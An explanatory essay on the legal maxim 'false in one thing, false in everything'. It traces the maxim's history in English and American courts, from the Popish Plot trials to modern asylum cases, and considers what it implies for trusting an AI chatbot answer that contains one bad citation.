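# False in one thing, false in everything: what the law of witness credibility implies for an AI answer with one bad citation

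## When one statement from a source proves false

*Falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, Latin for "false in one thing, false in everything", is a maxim of the law of evidence in England, the United States and other common-law countries. Its permissive form allows jurors who catch a witness lying about one matter to disbelieve that witness about everything else, and its mandatory form requires them to. English judges were applying the maxim by the late seventeenth century, and lawyers, who usually shorten it to *falsus in uno*, have argued over it ever since.

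The maxim addresses a problem that also arises outside court. A listener who can check only a few of a source's statements, and finds one of them false, must decide how much of the rest to believe. Checking everything would solve the problem, but a listener who could do that would not have needed the source. Jurors face this problem with witnesses, and editors face it with reporters. People who use AI chatbots now face it too, because the answers often cite articles and web pages, and some of those citations are bad.

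### Who decides what to believe in court

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors hear a piece of evidence, which lawyers call its admissibility. The jurors decide whether to believe it (its credibility) and how much it should count (its weight). UNC School of Government's *701.4 Preliminary Questions [Rule 104]*, a guide to North Carolina evidence law, illustrates this with a confession. If the judge rules that the police did not coerce the confession, the jurors hear it, but the defendant may still present evidence of coercion to them in the hope that they will give the confession little weight.

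Excluding testimony is therefore different from disbelieving it. Exclusion is all or nothing and happens before the jury hears the testimony, whereas jurors who have heard it can disbelieve it to different degrees. They can give a story half the weight, or accept one part and reject another. *Falsus in uno* is about disbelief, so it applies after the jurors have heard everything the lying witness said.

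Judges tell jurors what law to apply by reading them jury instructions. The Ninth Circuit's *3.1 Duties of Jury to Find Facts and Follow Law*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, says the jury's duty is "to decide the facts" and then to apply the law as the judge gives it. Committees of judges draft such models, which are not binding. The Ninth Circuit's *Manual of Model Criminal Jury Instructions* (2022) states that the court itself has not adopted them and that judges should adapt them to the case.

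The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses* lets jurors believe all, part, or none of what a witness says. They may consider how well the witness could see and remember the events, whether the witness has a stake in the outcome, and whether other evidence contradicts the account. People forget or misremember things, so a discrepancy alone is no reason to call testimony untrue. But if jurors decide that the witness "deliberately testified untruthfully about something important", they may choose to believe nothing the witness said, or accept the part they think is true and ignore the rest.

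This permissive form is common. Just Security's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a copy of an instruction proposed for a criminal trial that year, contains New York's wording, which gives jurors the same choice. So does New Jersey Courts' *False in One* (1998), although a footnote forbids judges to say "false in one, false in all" to the jury. California's instruction is slightly stronger, saying jurors "should consider" disbelieving everything from a deliberate liar, but it doesn't require them to do so.

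All of these instructions require the falsehood to be deliberate and to concern something important. In *Hinton v. State*, Chief Justice Smith (1922) quoted an old Mississippi instruction from an assault trial that adds a third condition. The jurors could disbelieve all the evidence of a witness who wilfully swore falsely to a material fact, but only if no other credible evidence corroborated it. The clearest modern definitions of "wilfully" and "material" come from the Ninth Circuit's *24.14 Perjury—Testimony (18 U.S.C. § 1621)*, the model instruction for the crime of lying under oath.

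A falsehood is wilful if the speaker tells it deliberately, knowing it to be false. An honest mistake is not wilful, however large. In *People v. Chue Vang*, a California defendant asked for a jury instruction to cover witnesses who "inaccurately testified" as well as those who lied. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court upheld the refusal. Writing for the court, Sims (2009) reasoned that experience shows deliberate liars cannot be trusted, but does not show the same about witnesses who are merely wrong on some points. Sims also reasoned that a jury could hardly decide any case if it could rely only on witnesses who made no errors.

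A statement is material if it tends to influence the decision or could do so. New Jersey uses a plainer phrase, a fact "significant to your decision". If a witness in a dispute over a roof repair lies that she is five years younger than she is, the falsehood is wilful but hardly material.

Corroboration is evidence from an independent source that supports a statement. It does not have to prove the statement by itself. In a perjury trial, for instance, the Ninth Circuit requires more than one witness's word to prove that the defendant's testimony was false, but the additional evidence only has to tend to show that it was.

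### How an AI answer comes to carry citations

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. Its citations can come from the model's memory or from documents the system looks up. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) call the memory route parametric because the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

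When a model cites from memory, it writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence. *GhostCite* (2026) traces invented references to the rigid format of academic citations, in which author, year, title and journal follow a fixed order. A model that has learned the pattern can fill each slot with something plausible without checking a library catalogue. People also make citation errors, but mostly through carelessness, such as copying a reference from someone else's list without opening the work. The prompt also affects whether a model cites at all. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put questions to ten models without asking for references and found no formal citations in 3,030 replies. The same models produced tens of thousands when the prompt asked for them.

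The other route starts with a search. According to Google, its Gemini models assess whether a web search would improve the answer, write and run one or more queries, and compose a reply from the results. The reply includes annotations that each link a stretch of text to a web address. In Google's sample, the sentence reporting that Spain won the Euro 2024 football final links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, on Spain's record number of titles, links to UEFA.

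A chatbot that can search does not always do so. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's documentation for developers, its Claude models search when a question depends on recent or changing information and answer questions about established facts without searching. Systems also differ in when they retrieve documents. Schreieder and colleagues counted designs that use outside sources and found that in 58 percent of them, the system retrieves documents before it writes. In others, it searches while writing, or the user supplies the documents. In 18 percent, it writes first and looks for support afterwards, which *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) calls post-hoc citation. A source found afterwards may well confirm the claim, but the system did not use it to produce the claim.

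Retrieving a source first does not guarantee that it shaped the answer either. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) separate the correctness of a citation (the source supports the claim) from its faithfulness (the model used the source). They gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same question twice, once with a document containing the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. That tendency depended in large part on a shallow cue, whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the most decisive factors. Larger and newer models may well work differently, but the experiment shows that answering and citing can be partly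 separate processes.

Even a citation from a real search needs careful reading. Anthropic's sample answer gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth as April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a link to Wikipedia and a short extract from the page. The extract includes the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader has to open the page to confirm the place. The web address itself may also be invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found such addresses even in answers from systems that had real search results.

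### Three kinds of bad citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether weight-loss medicines improve the health of people with high blood pressure. The references in its answer can be wrong in three ways.

An invented citation refers to a work that does not exist, though each part of the citation looks right. An AI answer might cite an article that was never written, crediting a trial to two cardiologists who do publish on the subject, in a journal that does print such trials. According to *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), invented citations usually have surnames from the right field in a new combination, a respectable journal, and a title close to a real one.

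A garbled citation refers to a real work but gets its title, author, page or date wrong. For example, an answer might cite a real trial published in 2019 but give the year as 2021. *CiteAudit* (2026) lists typical faults such as wrong years, wrong publication venues and identifier numbers that belong to another paper.

An unsupporting citation refers to a real work that does not contain what the answer cites it for. Every bibliographic detail may be correct. For example, an answer might cite a trial as evidence of a fall in strokes when the trial measured only weight and blood pressure.

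Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, draw nearly the same distinctions but call all of these errors hallucination, the usual term for false output from a language model. In practice, it can be hard to tell a garbled reference from an invented one. Liu and colleagues accepted a reference with a wrong volume number as long as the remaining details clearly pointed to one study. Naser used a program that scored each reference by its resemblance to catalogue records, with the title counting for most, and classed low scorers as fabricated. A second check of 75 of those found that 8 were real, evidently garbled badly enough to be classed as invented.

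The kinds also differ in how hard they are to detect. A search of a library catalogue will usually expose an invented or garbled citation within a minute or two. The search won't reveal that a citation fails to support its claim, so the reader has to open the work and find the passage. Someone who says "I checked the citation" may have done only the search.

None of the three proves that the claim itself is false. A citation adds a second statement, that a certain work supports the claim, and this statement can be false while the claim is true. For example, weight-loss medicines might reduce strokes even though the cited trial never counted strokes. In court, by contrast, the lie that jurors have caught is normally a false statement about the events themselves.

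### One bad citation in ten

Suppose the answer contains ten factual claims, each with its own citation. That number is realistic. When Liu and colleagues put medical questions of this sort to three chatbots with web search and asked for a list of studies, they got an average of 10.66 studies per answer. If the reader checks one citation and finds it bad, one claim has lost its support and the other nine remain unchecked.

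There are three main views on what to do next. The first is that the reader should disbelieve the whole answer, because a source that has made one false statement no longer deserves belief. The second is that the reader should weigh each of the ten claims separately, by its own plausibility and evidence, with the bad citation as one consideration among several. The third is that the reader should rely only on the claims that a separate source confirms and suspend judgment on the rest.

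Part of the disagreement is over whether it matters if the error was deliberate. The legal instructions give this great weight, and a model that fills in a citation template does not obviously know that the result is false. On a strict reading, the condition for *falsus in uno* would then not hold. But even without a lie, a reader may have good reason to distrust the other nine citations if a source that is wrong in one place is more likely to be wrong in others. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. At ρ = 0 the bad citation carries no information about the other nine, and at ρ = 1 all ten are right or wrong together. A shared cause can raise ρ without any intent to deceive, as when the model writes the whole answer from memory and so exposes every reference to the same risk of error.

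Witnesses also tend to sound truthful when they name a time, a place and a person who was there. Psychologists have tested whether verifiable detail, the kind a listener could check against a record, a device or an identifiable person, is a sign of an honest account. A citation is this kind of detail, since its purpose is to tell the reader where to check. A human liar who gives such detail risks being caught, but a language model runs no comparable risk when it fills in an author and a year.

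The views also differ on whether a juror who rejects the rest of a liar's testimony is inferring that it is probably false or penalizing the liar, who has forfeited the right to be heard. If disbelief is an inference, a reader of the ten-claim answer can keep a claim that they can confirm elsewhere, despite the bad citation next to it. If it is a penalty, the reader may have to reject that claim even though it is true, to make whoever supplied the answer more careful next time.

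## The case for disbelieving a witness caught in one lie

A juror who believes a witness is usually relying on the witness's word, because the juror was not there and cannot repeat the observation. The witness has sworn to tell the truth, and that one promise covers every statement in the testimony. If the witness knowingly said something false, the witness broke that promise, and it is no better a reason to believe the other statements than it was to believe the false one. Those statements may still be true, but the juror has lost the main reason for believing them.

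This argument is stronger than the Latin maxim suggests, because it doesn't require a liar's other statements to be false. By this argument, a fluent and consistent account doesn't restore the witness's credibility, since a capable liar would give one too. The argument best fits a period when English courts gave oaths far more weight than any court does now.

### Oaths and perjurers

Fisher (1997) argues in *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector* that early criminal courts presumed sworn evidence was true and based their legitimacy on the supposed divine power of the oath. Two witnesses swearing to opposite stories would have shown the public that the oath did not work, so the courts prevented such conflicts. Until the mid-sixteenth century, only the prosecution could call witnesses. From then until about 1700, people accused of a felony could call witnesses but could not have them sworn, and a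 jury in doubt could prefer the sworn side.

These rules gave a lying prosecution witness a large advantage, as the treason trials of the late 1670s showed. Informers claimed to have uncovered the Popish Plot, a Catholic conspiracy to kill Charles II, and several men were executed on such testimony. According to The National Archives' *Fictitious treasons*, the plot was based on deception, and its main figure was Titus Oates, a would-be clergyman whom Cambridge University had ejected. A defendant could not answer Oates's oath with an equal one, but he could try to catch Oates in a provable falsehood and argue that an oath broken once was worth nothing. The maxim took hold in English courts in the treason trials of this period.

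The common law also had a separate rule that barred convicted perjurers from testifying. A royal pardon let them testify, but jurors could still disbelieve them. When the Earl of Castlemaine stood trial over the plot in 1680, the prosecution's second witness, Thomas Dangerfield, had sixteen convictions for infamous offences and a recent pardon. Chief Justice Scroggs let him testify, then asked the jurors to consider whether becoming a witness had made him a saint. They acquitted Castlemaine.

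### Story's argument in *The Santissima Trinidad*

The best-known American statement of the mandatory form comes from a dispute over a cargo of dye. In 1817 the Spanish consul at Norfolk, Virginia, sued for goods that two armed ships, the Independencia del Sud and the Altravida, had taken from two Spanish ships at sea. The U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case lists 89 bales of cochineal, two bales of jalap (a purgative root) and a box of vanilla. The captor, James Chaytor, was a Baltimore man with a commission from Buenos Aires, then fighting Spain for independence. The Spanish owners could get their goods back if Chaytor had illegally armed or reinforced his ships in American ports. The consul's witnesses swore that he had, but they contradicted one another, and some had sworn to things they must have known were false.

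In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), counsel for the owners argued that witnesses who agree on the important fact deserve belief on that fact, whatever else they get wrong. Justice Story accepted this only with many qualifications. He asked whether each discrepancy could be an honest mistake. If the point is immaterial and easy to get wrong, the likely cause is "the infirmity of the human mind". But people do not, in his view, make honest mistakes about the country of their birth, where they have lived, or whether they sailed on a particular voyage. When a witness is wrong about such a fact, Story wrote, it is extremely difficult to avoid the charge of deliberate falsehood, and courts "are bound, upon principles of law, and morality and justice," to apply the maxim. He then asked what ground for belief could remain once a witness had shown "such gross insensibility" to the difference between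 truth and falsehood.

The first half of this argument is careful. Since nobody can look into a witness's mind, Story inferred the lie from the kind of fact involved. The second half is less careful in going from one deliberate falsehood to a general indifference to truth. It also has a moral tone that already appears in *The Betsy*, an 1815 case from the federal circuit court in Massachusetts. A merchant firm had overstated its share of a captured cargo in a false invoice and affidavit, and later produced good proof of what it really owned. The court wrote that this proof would normally have been entirely satisfactory, and that the only difficulty was the earlier fraud. It called the maxim one of "sound morals", which sounds at least as much like a penalty as an inference.

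Story put the unreliable witnesses aside and decided *The Santissima Trinidad* on independent evidence, most of it from Chaytor's own side, rather than on the maxim. Chaytor admitted that several men had enlisted at Baltimore, his witnesses put the number at about thirty, and the Altravida had taken on a crew of about twenty-five there. The Spanish owners won even though the unreliable witnesses were theirs. Story's disbelief removed those witnesses' testimony from the case but did not count as evidence that the opposite was true.

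Later courts had trouble with Story's word "bound." In *United States v. Baldwin* (1959), a military appeal, defence lawyers cited the passage to argue that the trial court should have received an instruction on the maxim. Judge Latimer pointed out that Story was deciding the facts himself in an admiralty case, so he had no instructions to give. Latimer also quoted a 1932 decision in which a federal appeals court read the passage as a comment on the weight of the evidence, not intended as a rule for all cases.

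### Judge or jury in North Carolina

North Carolina's judges came closer than Story to a truly mandatory rule, then abandoned it. The North Carolina Supreme Court's *State v. Jim* (1828) concerned a man sentenced to death for an assault that only one witness, Mary Rittenhouse, directly described. A lawyer testified that her account differed materially from the one she had given at an earlier trial. The trial judge told the jurors they could reject the part of a witness's testimony they did not believe and act on the rest.

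The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Judge Henderson wrote that once jurors are satisfied that a witness has lied corruptly, they must "disregard all that he swore to". He reasoned from the rule that barred convicted perjurers from testifying. Jurors might well believe a convicted perjurer, or someone who had taken no oath, but the law does not let them hear either, because a verdict has to rest on what the law accepts as testimony. Henderson saw no difference in principle between a witness whom an earlier jury had convicted of perjury and one whom the present jury had just caught lying. But the evidence of lying had to be strong enough that the jurors would convict the witness of perjury, and if they had doubts, they remained free to believe him. Chief Justice Taylor reached the same result with a shorter argument, saying that faith in a witness cannot be "partial or fractional".

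The rule lasted until *State v. Williams*, an 1855 murder case in the North Carolina Supreme Court. At trial, a prosecution witness named Jordan Motly admitted under cross-examination that he had withheld evidence from the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges. The accused had told him that a full account would go badly for him, and Motly had promised to say no more than he had to. He had persuaded the grand jurors to let him just answer their questions, so the worst facts never came up. The defence asked the judge to tell the trial jury to ignore Motly's testimony, arguing that he had confessed to perjury. The judge refused and let the jurors decide how much weight to give it, and they convicted.

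The North Carolina Supreme Court upheld the conviction and, in effect, discarded the mandatory form of the maxim. It could find no such rule in any English law report or treatise. In an English case of 1809, a woman had admitted swearing falsely about who had fathered her child, and the judges still let her testify, though they noted that a jury might have good reason to disbelieve her entirely. The North Carolina court traced the maxim to church, admiralty and equity courts, where judges decide the facts and tend to develop fixed rules for doing so. It considered such rules unsuitable for jurors, whose belief depends on details as small as a witness's manner and looks. It also reasoned that excluding a confessed liar made little sense when a confessed murderer could testify and have a jury weigh his evidence.

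The court's most damaging argument against the mandatory form of the rule was about witnesses who change their story. Suppose a witness lies at a first trial and tells the truth at a second. The jurors can conclude that the first account was a lie only because they accept the second, and the mandatory form would then require them to ignore testimony they have just found to be true. If they think the second account is the lie, they will ignore it even without the rule.

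Henderson had an answer of sorts, since other rules of evidence already keep believable testimony from jurors. But that answer holds only if a fixed rule leads to the truth more often than jurors' own judgment does, and he gave no reason to think so. Only the permissive form survived *Williams*.

### Why the falsehood must be wilful and material

Whether one falsehood should lead jurors to doubt the rest of a witness's testimony depends on whether the witness knew it was false. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on evidence, gives the standard explanation in section 1013 of his treatise, though he thought little of the maxim as a jury instruction. A person can be wrong on one point through a failure of memory, observation or skill and still be reliable on others, but someone who knowingly misstates a fact is "equally likely to do the same thing repeatedly". Wigmore therefore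 concluded that the maxim requires a conscious falsehood.

A lie gives more reason than an honest mistake to doubt the rest of a witness's testimony. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car may have seen it under a street lamp, and the bad light has no bearing on whether she heard the driver shout. But if she knows the car was blue and swears it was red, she is willing to say what she doesn't believe, and that willingness could affect anything else she says.

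The maxim also requires the lie to be material. People tell small lies out of vanity, politeness or embarrassment, and those motives may not apply to the question before the court. A lie on a material point shows that the witness is willing to mislead the court about what it has to decide. In a North Carolina case of 1854, a prosecution witness could not say whether a tree in the yard stood a quarter of a mile or less from the house. The answer was odd, but the distance was immaterial, so the court held that the maxim did not apply.

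In *Simpson v. Miller* (1910), an Oregon civil case in which the witnesses disagreed, the judge left out the requirement of wilfulness. He told the jurors to distrust, in all other respects, any witness who was "false in one part of his testimony", a phrase from an Oregon statute. He then added his own explanation that a witness could be false intentionally or by mistake, and that the rule applied in either case.

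The defendant lost and appealed on two grounds. One was that the judge should have limited the first part of the instruction to witnesses who testified falsely on purpose. Justice Slater agreed that in states without such a statute, a judge who leaves out "willfully" or "upon a material point" errs. But California and Montana had the same statute as Oregon, and their courts had come to accept instructions that followed its wording. California's judges had wavered, in one case reversing a judgment because the trial judge had struck out "upon a material matter", and warning that the bare code provision would mislead people without legal training. Slater followed the later, more lenient decisions. He held that the judge had read out the state's law correctly and that a defendant who wanted a fuller explanation should have asked for one.

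The other objection succeeded. Slater held that the judge had contradicted practically every court and textbook writer by counting a mistaken witness as a false one. Wigmore had listed a few decisions in which he thought judges had carelessly applied the maxim to mere error, but Slater found that none of them really conflicted with the principle. He reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial.

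The added explanation mattered because the witnesses at this trial disagreed. When witnesses disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong, and an instruction that treats a mistake as a lie lets jurors discard all of an honest witness's testimony over one error. Slater observed that contradiction does not prove error, since jurors may believe a witness whom others contradict.

### The maxim in asylum cases

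The maxim is most influential today in American immigration courts, where a judge decides the facts without a jury. People who apply for asylum must show that they have suffered persecution, or have good reason to fear it, because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. The events happened abroad, and often no other witness can come to court, so the law allows applicants to win on their own testimony, without other evidence, if the judge finds it credible. The case for the maxim is strongest here because the judge may have little to go on except the applicant's word.

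Felix Siewe, from Cameroon, said that the police had jailed and beaten him for his work as campaign manager for an opposition candidate. To prove his appointment, he produced a letter dated June 5, 2002, which gave the election date as June 30. But on June 5 the election was still set for June 23, and the government postponed it only after the polls had opened on June 23. Siewe also produced a copy of an arrest warrant that listed five children, although he had two. The immigration judge did not believe him. In *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld the decision. It reasoned that a single false document or instance of false testimony can "infect the balance" of an applicant's uncorroborated evidence if the applicant is responsible for it.

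The court then set five limits on the maxim:

1. A finding that some evidence is false does not excuse the judge from assessing evidence with independent corroboration. For example, a record that a hospital sends directly to the court does not depend on the applicant's honesty.
2. The maxim does not cover false documents that the applicant needed in order to escape persecution. Someone who flees the police on a forged passport has deceived a border guard, but the forgery fits the story and may even support it.
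3. False evidence that is wholly ancillary to the claim may not be enough, by itself, to discredit all of the applicant's uncorroborated evidence on the points that matter.
4. A false statement in an airport interview may not be enough either, depending on the circumstances. An applicant who has just landed may be exhausted, frightened of officials or unable to follow the interpreter.
5. The maxim does not apply to a false document if the applicant did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was false. A relative at home might have bought it from a dishonest clerk.

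The limit on ancillary evidence is the weakest. In *Mu Lin Chen v. Holder* (2010), the Second Circuit cited the same passage of *Siewe* as authority that even ancillary falsehoods may support applying the maxim. The limits on escape documents and airport interviews account for why the person lied, which the old jury instructions did not.

None of the five helped the applicant in the Second Circuit's *Wang v. McHenry* (2025). Yiwen Wang admitted that her first asylum application, which described a police beating for her Christian faith, was false. She then claimed to fear persecution as a Jehovah's Witness. Her new evidence included unsworn statements from a church, her mother and a witness to her religious activities. The immigration judge gave this evidence little weight because she had attended a Christian church to gather evidence for the invented claim. In the case of an applicant named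 Bah, the Second Circuit (2010) agreed that the system should encourage people to take back false claims, but held that immigration judges need not then believe the new ones.

### One claim or two: *Li v. Holder*

Enying Li's case raised the question of whether a lie about one claim can discredit another. Li, from China, said that the authorities had forced her to have an abortion. She also said that police had later raided a church service in her home, detained her for about ten days and hit her with an electric stick. The immigration judge found two problems with the church story. Li said she was unbaptized because new members had to wait six to twelve months, yet she had attended for nineteen months. She also linked her passport application to trouble with the police over the church, although she had applied before that trouble began. Neither problem concerned the abortion, but the judge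 rejected both claims.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one. In *Li v. Holder*, Judge Bea (2013) reasoned that the oath of a person who wilfully lies about one material matter is not "worth anything", and that the person is probably lying about other things. Li was the only source for both claims, so both depended on her credibility. Bea also argued that if a lie defeated only the claim it concerned, applicants would have a reason to make as many claims as possible, hoping that one would escape contradiction. He accepted that the maxim should not apply where the truth of a claim doesn't depend on the applicant's honesty. For instance, an applicant may fear punishment under China's one-child policy because she has two American-born children, and she still has two children even if she has lied about something else.

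Judge Christen dissented. Under the law that applied to Li's case, a finding against an applicant's credibility had to concern the heart of the claim, and Christen thought each claim needed its own finding. Immigration court proceedings of all kinds took an average of 580 days, not counting appeals, long enough for honest people's memories to change, and people who flee persecution cannot always collect documents. Christen also accused the majority of taking the maxim from *Siewe* without its limits. The Second Circuit had applied it to uncorroborated evidence, but Li's immigration judge never examined the abortion claim, so nobody would learn whether she had evidence to support it.

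Bea's opinion is weakest where it treats Li's inconsistencies as lies. He insisted that the maxim covers only wilful falsehood, not innocent mistakes or faded memories, but he cited no separate finding that Li knew her answers were false. Her testimony about dates was muddled, and she may have misunderstood her church's rule on baptism. Story's examples, such as a witness's country of birth, leave much less room for an honest explanation. The incentive argument is sounder, but it justifies rejecting a witness's second claim even if that claim is true, so it is an argument for punishing the witness.

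### Marriage fraud in *Ani v. Bondi*

Since Congress changed the law with the REAL ID Act in 2005, an immigration judge weighs all the circumstances and may count any falsehood, whether or not it goes to the heart of the claim. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held in *Alam v. Garland* that no fixed number of inconsistencies decides whether an applicant is credible. It was therefore unclear whether the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" still applied.

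In October 2025 the court decided that it did, in a case where the lie was much clearer than Li's. Daniel Ani, a Nigerian, had applied for permanent residence as the husband of an American woman. She told an immigration officer that he had paid her $6,000 to marry him, and Ani signed a sworn statement admitting it. Years later he applied for asylum as a supporter of a Biafran separatist movement. He testified that police had raided its meetings, killed other members and tortured him in custody. He also testified that his marriage had been genuine and that the officer had pressured him into signing.

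The immigration judge found much of Ani's asylum testimony believable, forthright and largely consistent, and a Nigerian newspaper had named him as someone who escaped the police in 2004. She disbelieved him anyway, because he had tried to cheat the immigration system once and was still denying it in her courtroom.

Bress (2025), in *Ani v. Bondi*, upheld that decision for a unanimous court and held that the maxim still applies to "material and conscious" falsehoods, even after the statute and *Alam*. A typographical error or a careless slip on a side detail does not trigger it. Deliberately deceiving immigration authorities can be enough by itself, even if the deception has nothing to do with the asylum claim. Bress called the result a "permissible inference", so another immigration judge could lawfully have believed Ani on the same evidence.

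An applicant in Ani's position can still win on appeal, but only if the rest of the record compels a different conclusion. Consistent testimony alone is not enough. Bress acknowledged that this would be difficult, and noted that Ani had identified no case in which an applicant had won this way after deliberately deceiving the authorities. An earlier opinion had gone further and stated that such a lie "always" supports disbelief, but Bress read it as allowing an exception when the evidence compels the contrary.

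After disbelieving Ani, the immigration judge still considered what the other evidence proved on its own. The newspaper article supported Ani's account of the 2004 escape but mentioned no injury, and the events it described were too old to show that anyone was still looking for him.

### A stable disposition to lie

Ani's marriage had nothing to do with his account of police violence. A lie about one can be evidence about the other only if it reveals a lasting trait in the liar that carries over from subject to subject. Wigmore, Story and Bea all assumed that it does and treated this as common sense. The Second Circuit in *Siewe* likewise called the maxim a "natural and instinctive tool" for fact-finders.

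North Carolina's attorney general challenged this assumption in *State v. Williams*, arguing that a witness who had lied earlier might have reformed by the time of the trial, and that reform became more likely as time passed. The court replied that the law barred convicted perjurers from testifying even ten years after the offence. That reply shows that the law was consistent, but it doesn't address whether people change.

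Motive can also connect one lie with the next. Ani wanted permission to stay in the United States when he paid for a marriage, and he wanted the same thing when he described the police raids. Motly, by contrast, wanted to protect the accused man, which gave him no reason to invent evidence against that man later. If lies come mainly from the situation, Motly's silence before the grand jury casts little doubt on his trial testimony, but it casts much more if they come mainly from character.

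Motive cannot replace character entirely, though. Every asylum applicant, honest or not, wants to stay, so the immigration judge knew about Ani's incentive before learning of the marriage. The judge learned something new from the fraud only if some people give in to that incentive more readily than others, and if those who gave in once are likely to do so again.

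## The case for weighing each statement separately

*Rex v. Teal* (1809) was the English case about the woman who had sworn falsely about her child's father. Lord Ellenborough, the Lord Chief Justice, said it does not follow that someone who has sworn falsely about a particular fact "can never afterwards feel the obligation of an oath". He did not deny that the lie counted against her, but he left the jurors to decide what else they believed.

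Justice Appleton gave fuller reasons for the same position in *Parsons v. Huff* (1856). The trial judge in that Maine case had told the jurors that they "might properly regard" a corruptly false witness as unworthy of belief, and that they ought to credit his testimony only where other evidence corroborated it. Although the instruction began as a permission, Appleton read it as an order and granted a new trial. He reasoned that jurors had the power to reject everything a liar said, but that requiring them to do so could force them to "disregard as false what in truth they believe".

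He argued that people lie when their hopes, fears and loyalties give them more reason to lie than to tell the truth, and that this balance can differ from one fact to the next within the same testimony. Suppose a merchant sues over a late shipment. He may lie about the date of the order, because his claim depends on it, but tell the truth about what the crates contained, which doesn't affect his claim. If a court must infer from his lie about the date that he also lied about the crates, it ignores his reason for lying. Such a rule also fixes the value of testimony before anyone knows what the witness will say or why.

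This is enough to reject a rule that treats all of a liar's statements alike, but a lie can still count against the other statements when they are weighed separately. The merchant who lied about the order date to win his case has the same reason to lie about whether the carrier promised early delivery. By Appleton's test, Daniel Ani's paid marriage counts against his asylum testimony, because both served his wish to stay in the United States. Appleton accepted that a proven lie is "a circumstance of grave import" and objected only to making disbelief compulsory.

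### Wigmore's charges against the maxim

John Henry Wigmore, whose explanation of the wilfulness condition is in the previous section, thought the maxim did not belong in jury instructions. American judges who turned against it often quote a passage from his treatise that Parker (1948) reproduced in *Virginian Ry. Co. v. Armentrout*. The passage makes several criticisms in two sentences, some stronger than others.

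Wigmore objects that the weak form of the maxim is trivial. If it means only that a liar may be lying about other things too, it contains "a kernel of truth which no one needs to be told". He calls the stronger forms "absolutely false as a maxim of life". Most people know someone who lies about some subjects and not others. A patient who understates his drinking to a doctor may describe his allergies accurately. This second objection is hard to answer, but it applies to the mandatory form, and a defender of the permissive form can agree with it.

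Wigmore also thought the maxim useless to a jury, because it describes something jurors may do anyway. That is true of the permissive form, but also of much else that judges tell jurors. A standard instruction reminds them to consider how well a witness could see and whether the witness has a stake in the outcome, which most adults already know to do. Jurors are in an unfamiliar place with unfamiliar rules, and it may help them to hear that they can use their ordinary judgment. If the maxim were only superfluous, there would be little reason to abolish it.

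His last charge, that the maxim does harm in practice, is therefore the important one. He wrote that people often misunderstand how much force it has, and that lawyers use it to get new trials over points "wholly unimportant in themselves". Reported cases support this. The Georgia Court of Appeals (1922) reversed the judgment in an injury case because the trial judge had refused to read the jurors the state's version of the rule. In *Macchia v. Marsigliano*, a New York court ordered a new trial partly because the judge had put the rule too strongly, calling it the jurors' "clear duty" to disregard a liar's whole testimony. In *Simpson v. Miller*, the verdict was overturned because the Oregon judge had tried to explain the rule.

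### The engineer in *Armentrout*

The instruction may have done real damage in *Armentrout*. A reversing locomotive in Raleigh County, West Virginia, had cut off a baby's hands and parts of his arms. The railway's defence depended on the engineer, Murdock, the only witness who saw the accident. He testified that he had kept a proper lookout, and that as soon as he recognized the object on the track as a baby, he had braked, put sand on the rails and reversed the engine.

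The evidence conflicted on whether there was sand on the rails afterwards. The trial judge told the jurors that the sand mattered mainly for what it showed about Murdock's credibility, and that if he had knowingly lied about it, they need not believe anything he said. The judge then turned to two of the injured child's brothers, who said Murdock, the engineer, had been waving to them instead of watching the track. At an earlier trial Murdock had said he could not have waved to them from the way he was sitting. He now explained that he meant he could not have done so without turning around. The judge told the jurors that the earlier statement "wasn't so". They awarded the child $160,000.

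Parker, writing for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia and neighbouring states, held that these comments had unfairly prejudiced the jury and that the award was excessive. Murdock could have misremembered, in the excitement of an accident, whether he sanded the rails, and his explanation about the waving seemed reasonable and honest to Parker. The trial judge had also applied the materiality condition backwards, telling the jurors that a fact mattered little to the case and then offering it as grounds for discarding the testimony on which the whole defence rested.

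Parker went further and wrote that the maxim "has little or no place in modern jurisprudence". Like Henderson in *State v. Jim*, he connected it with the old rule that barred convicted perjurers from testifying. Over time, courts had weakened the maxim until it meant only that jurors may disbelieve a witness they think is lying. Jurors already know that, so if a judge says it about a particular witness, they learn only that the judge thinks the witness lied.

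### A shoplifting trial in Washington

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals abandoned even the permissive form of the maxim in *Kinard v. United States* (1980). Henry Tydings, a security officer at a Hecht Company department store, testified that he saw Kinard put what looked like bedsheets into a store shopping bag, walk past several cash registers and head for an exit. Another officer, Claude Nelson, stopped Kinard short of the door. Kinard had four sheets and two pillowcases.

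The two officers disagreed about what happened later. Tydings said he had not discussed the case with Nelson before the trial, but Nelson said they had. Tydings also reported that Kinard said after his arrest that he was exchanging the sheets, but Nelson had heard no such claim. Kinard's aunt supported the exchange story. She said she had given him a set to take back, but the set she described had two sheets, not four.

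Kinard's lawyer asked for the permissive instruction because the officers disagreed about whether they had talked. The judge refused, and the jury convicted Kinard of attempted petit larceny. On appeal, Judge Harris upheld the conviction and ruled that judges in the District should no longer give the instruction.

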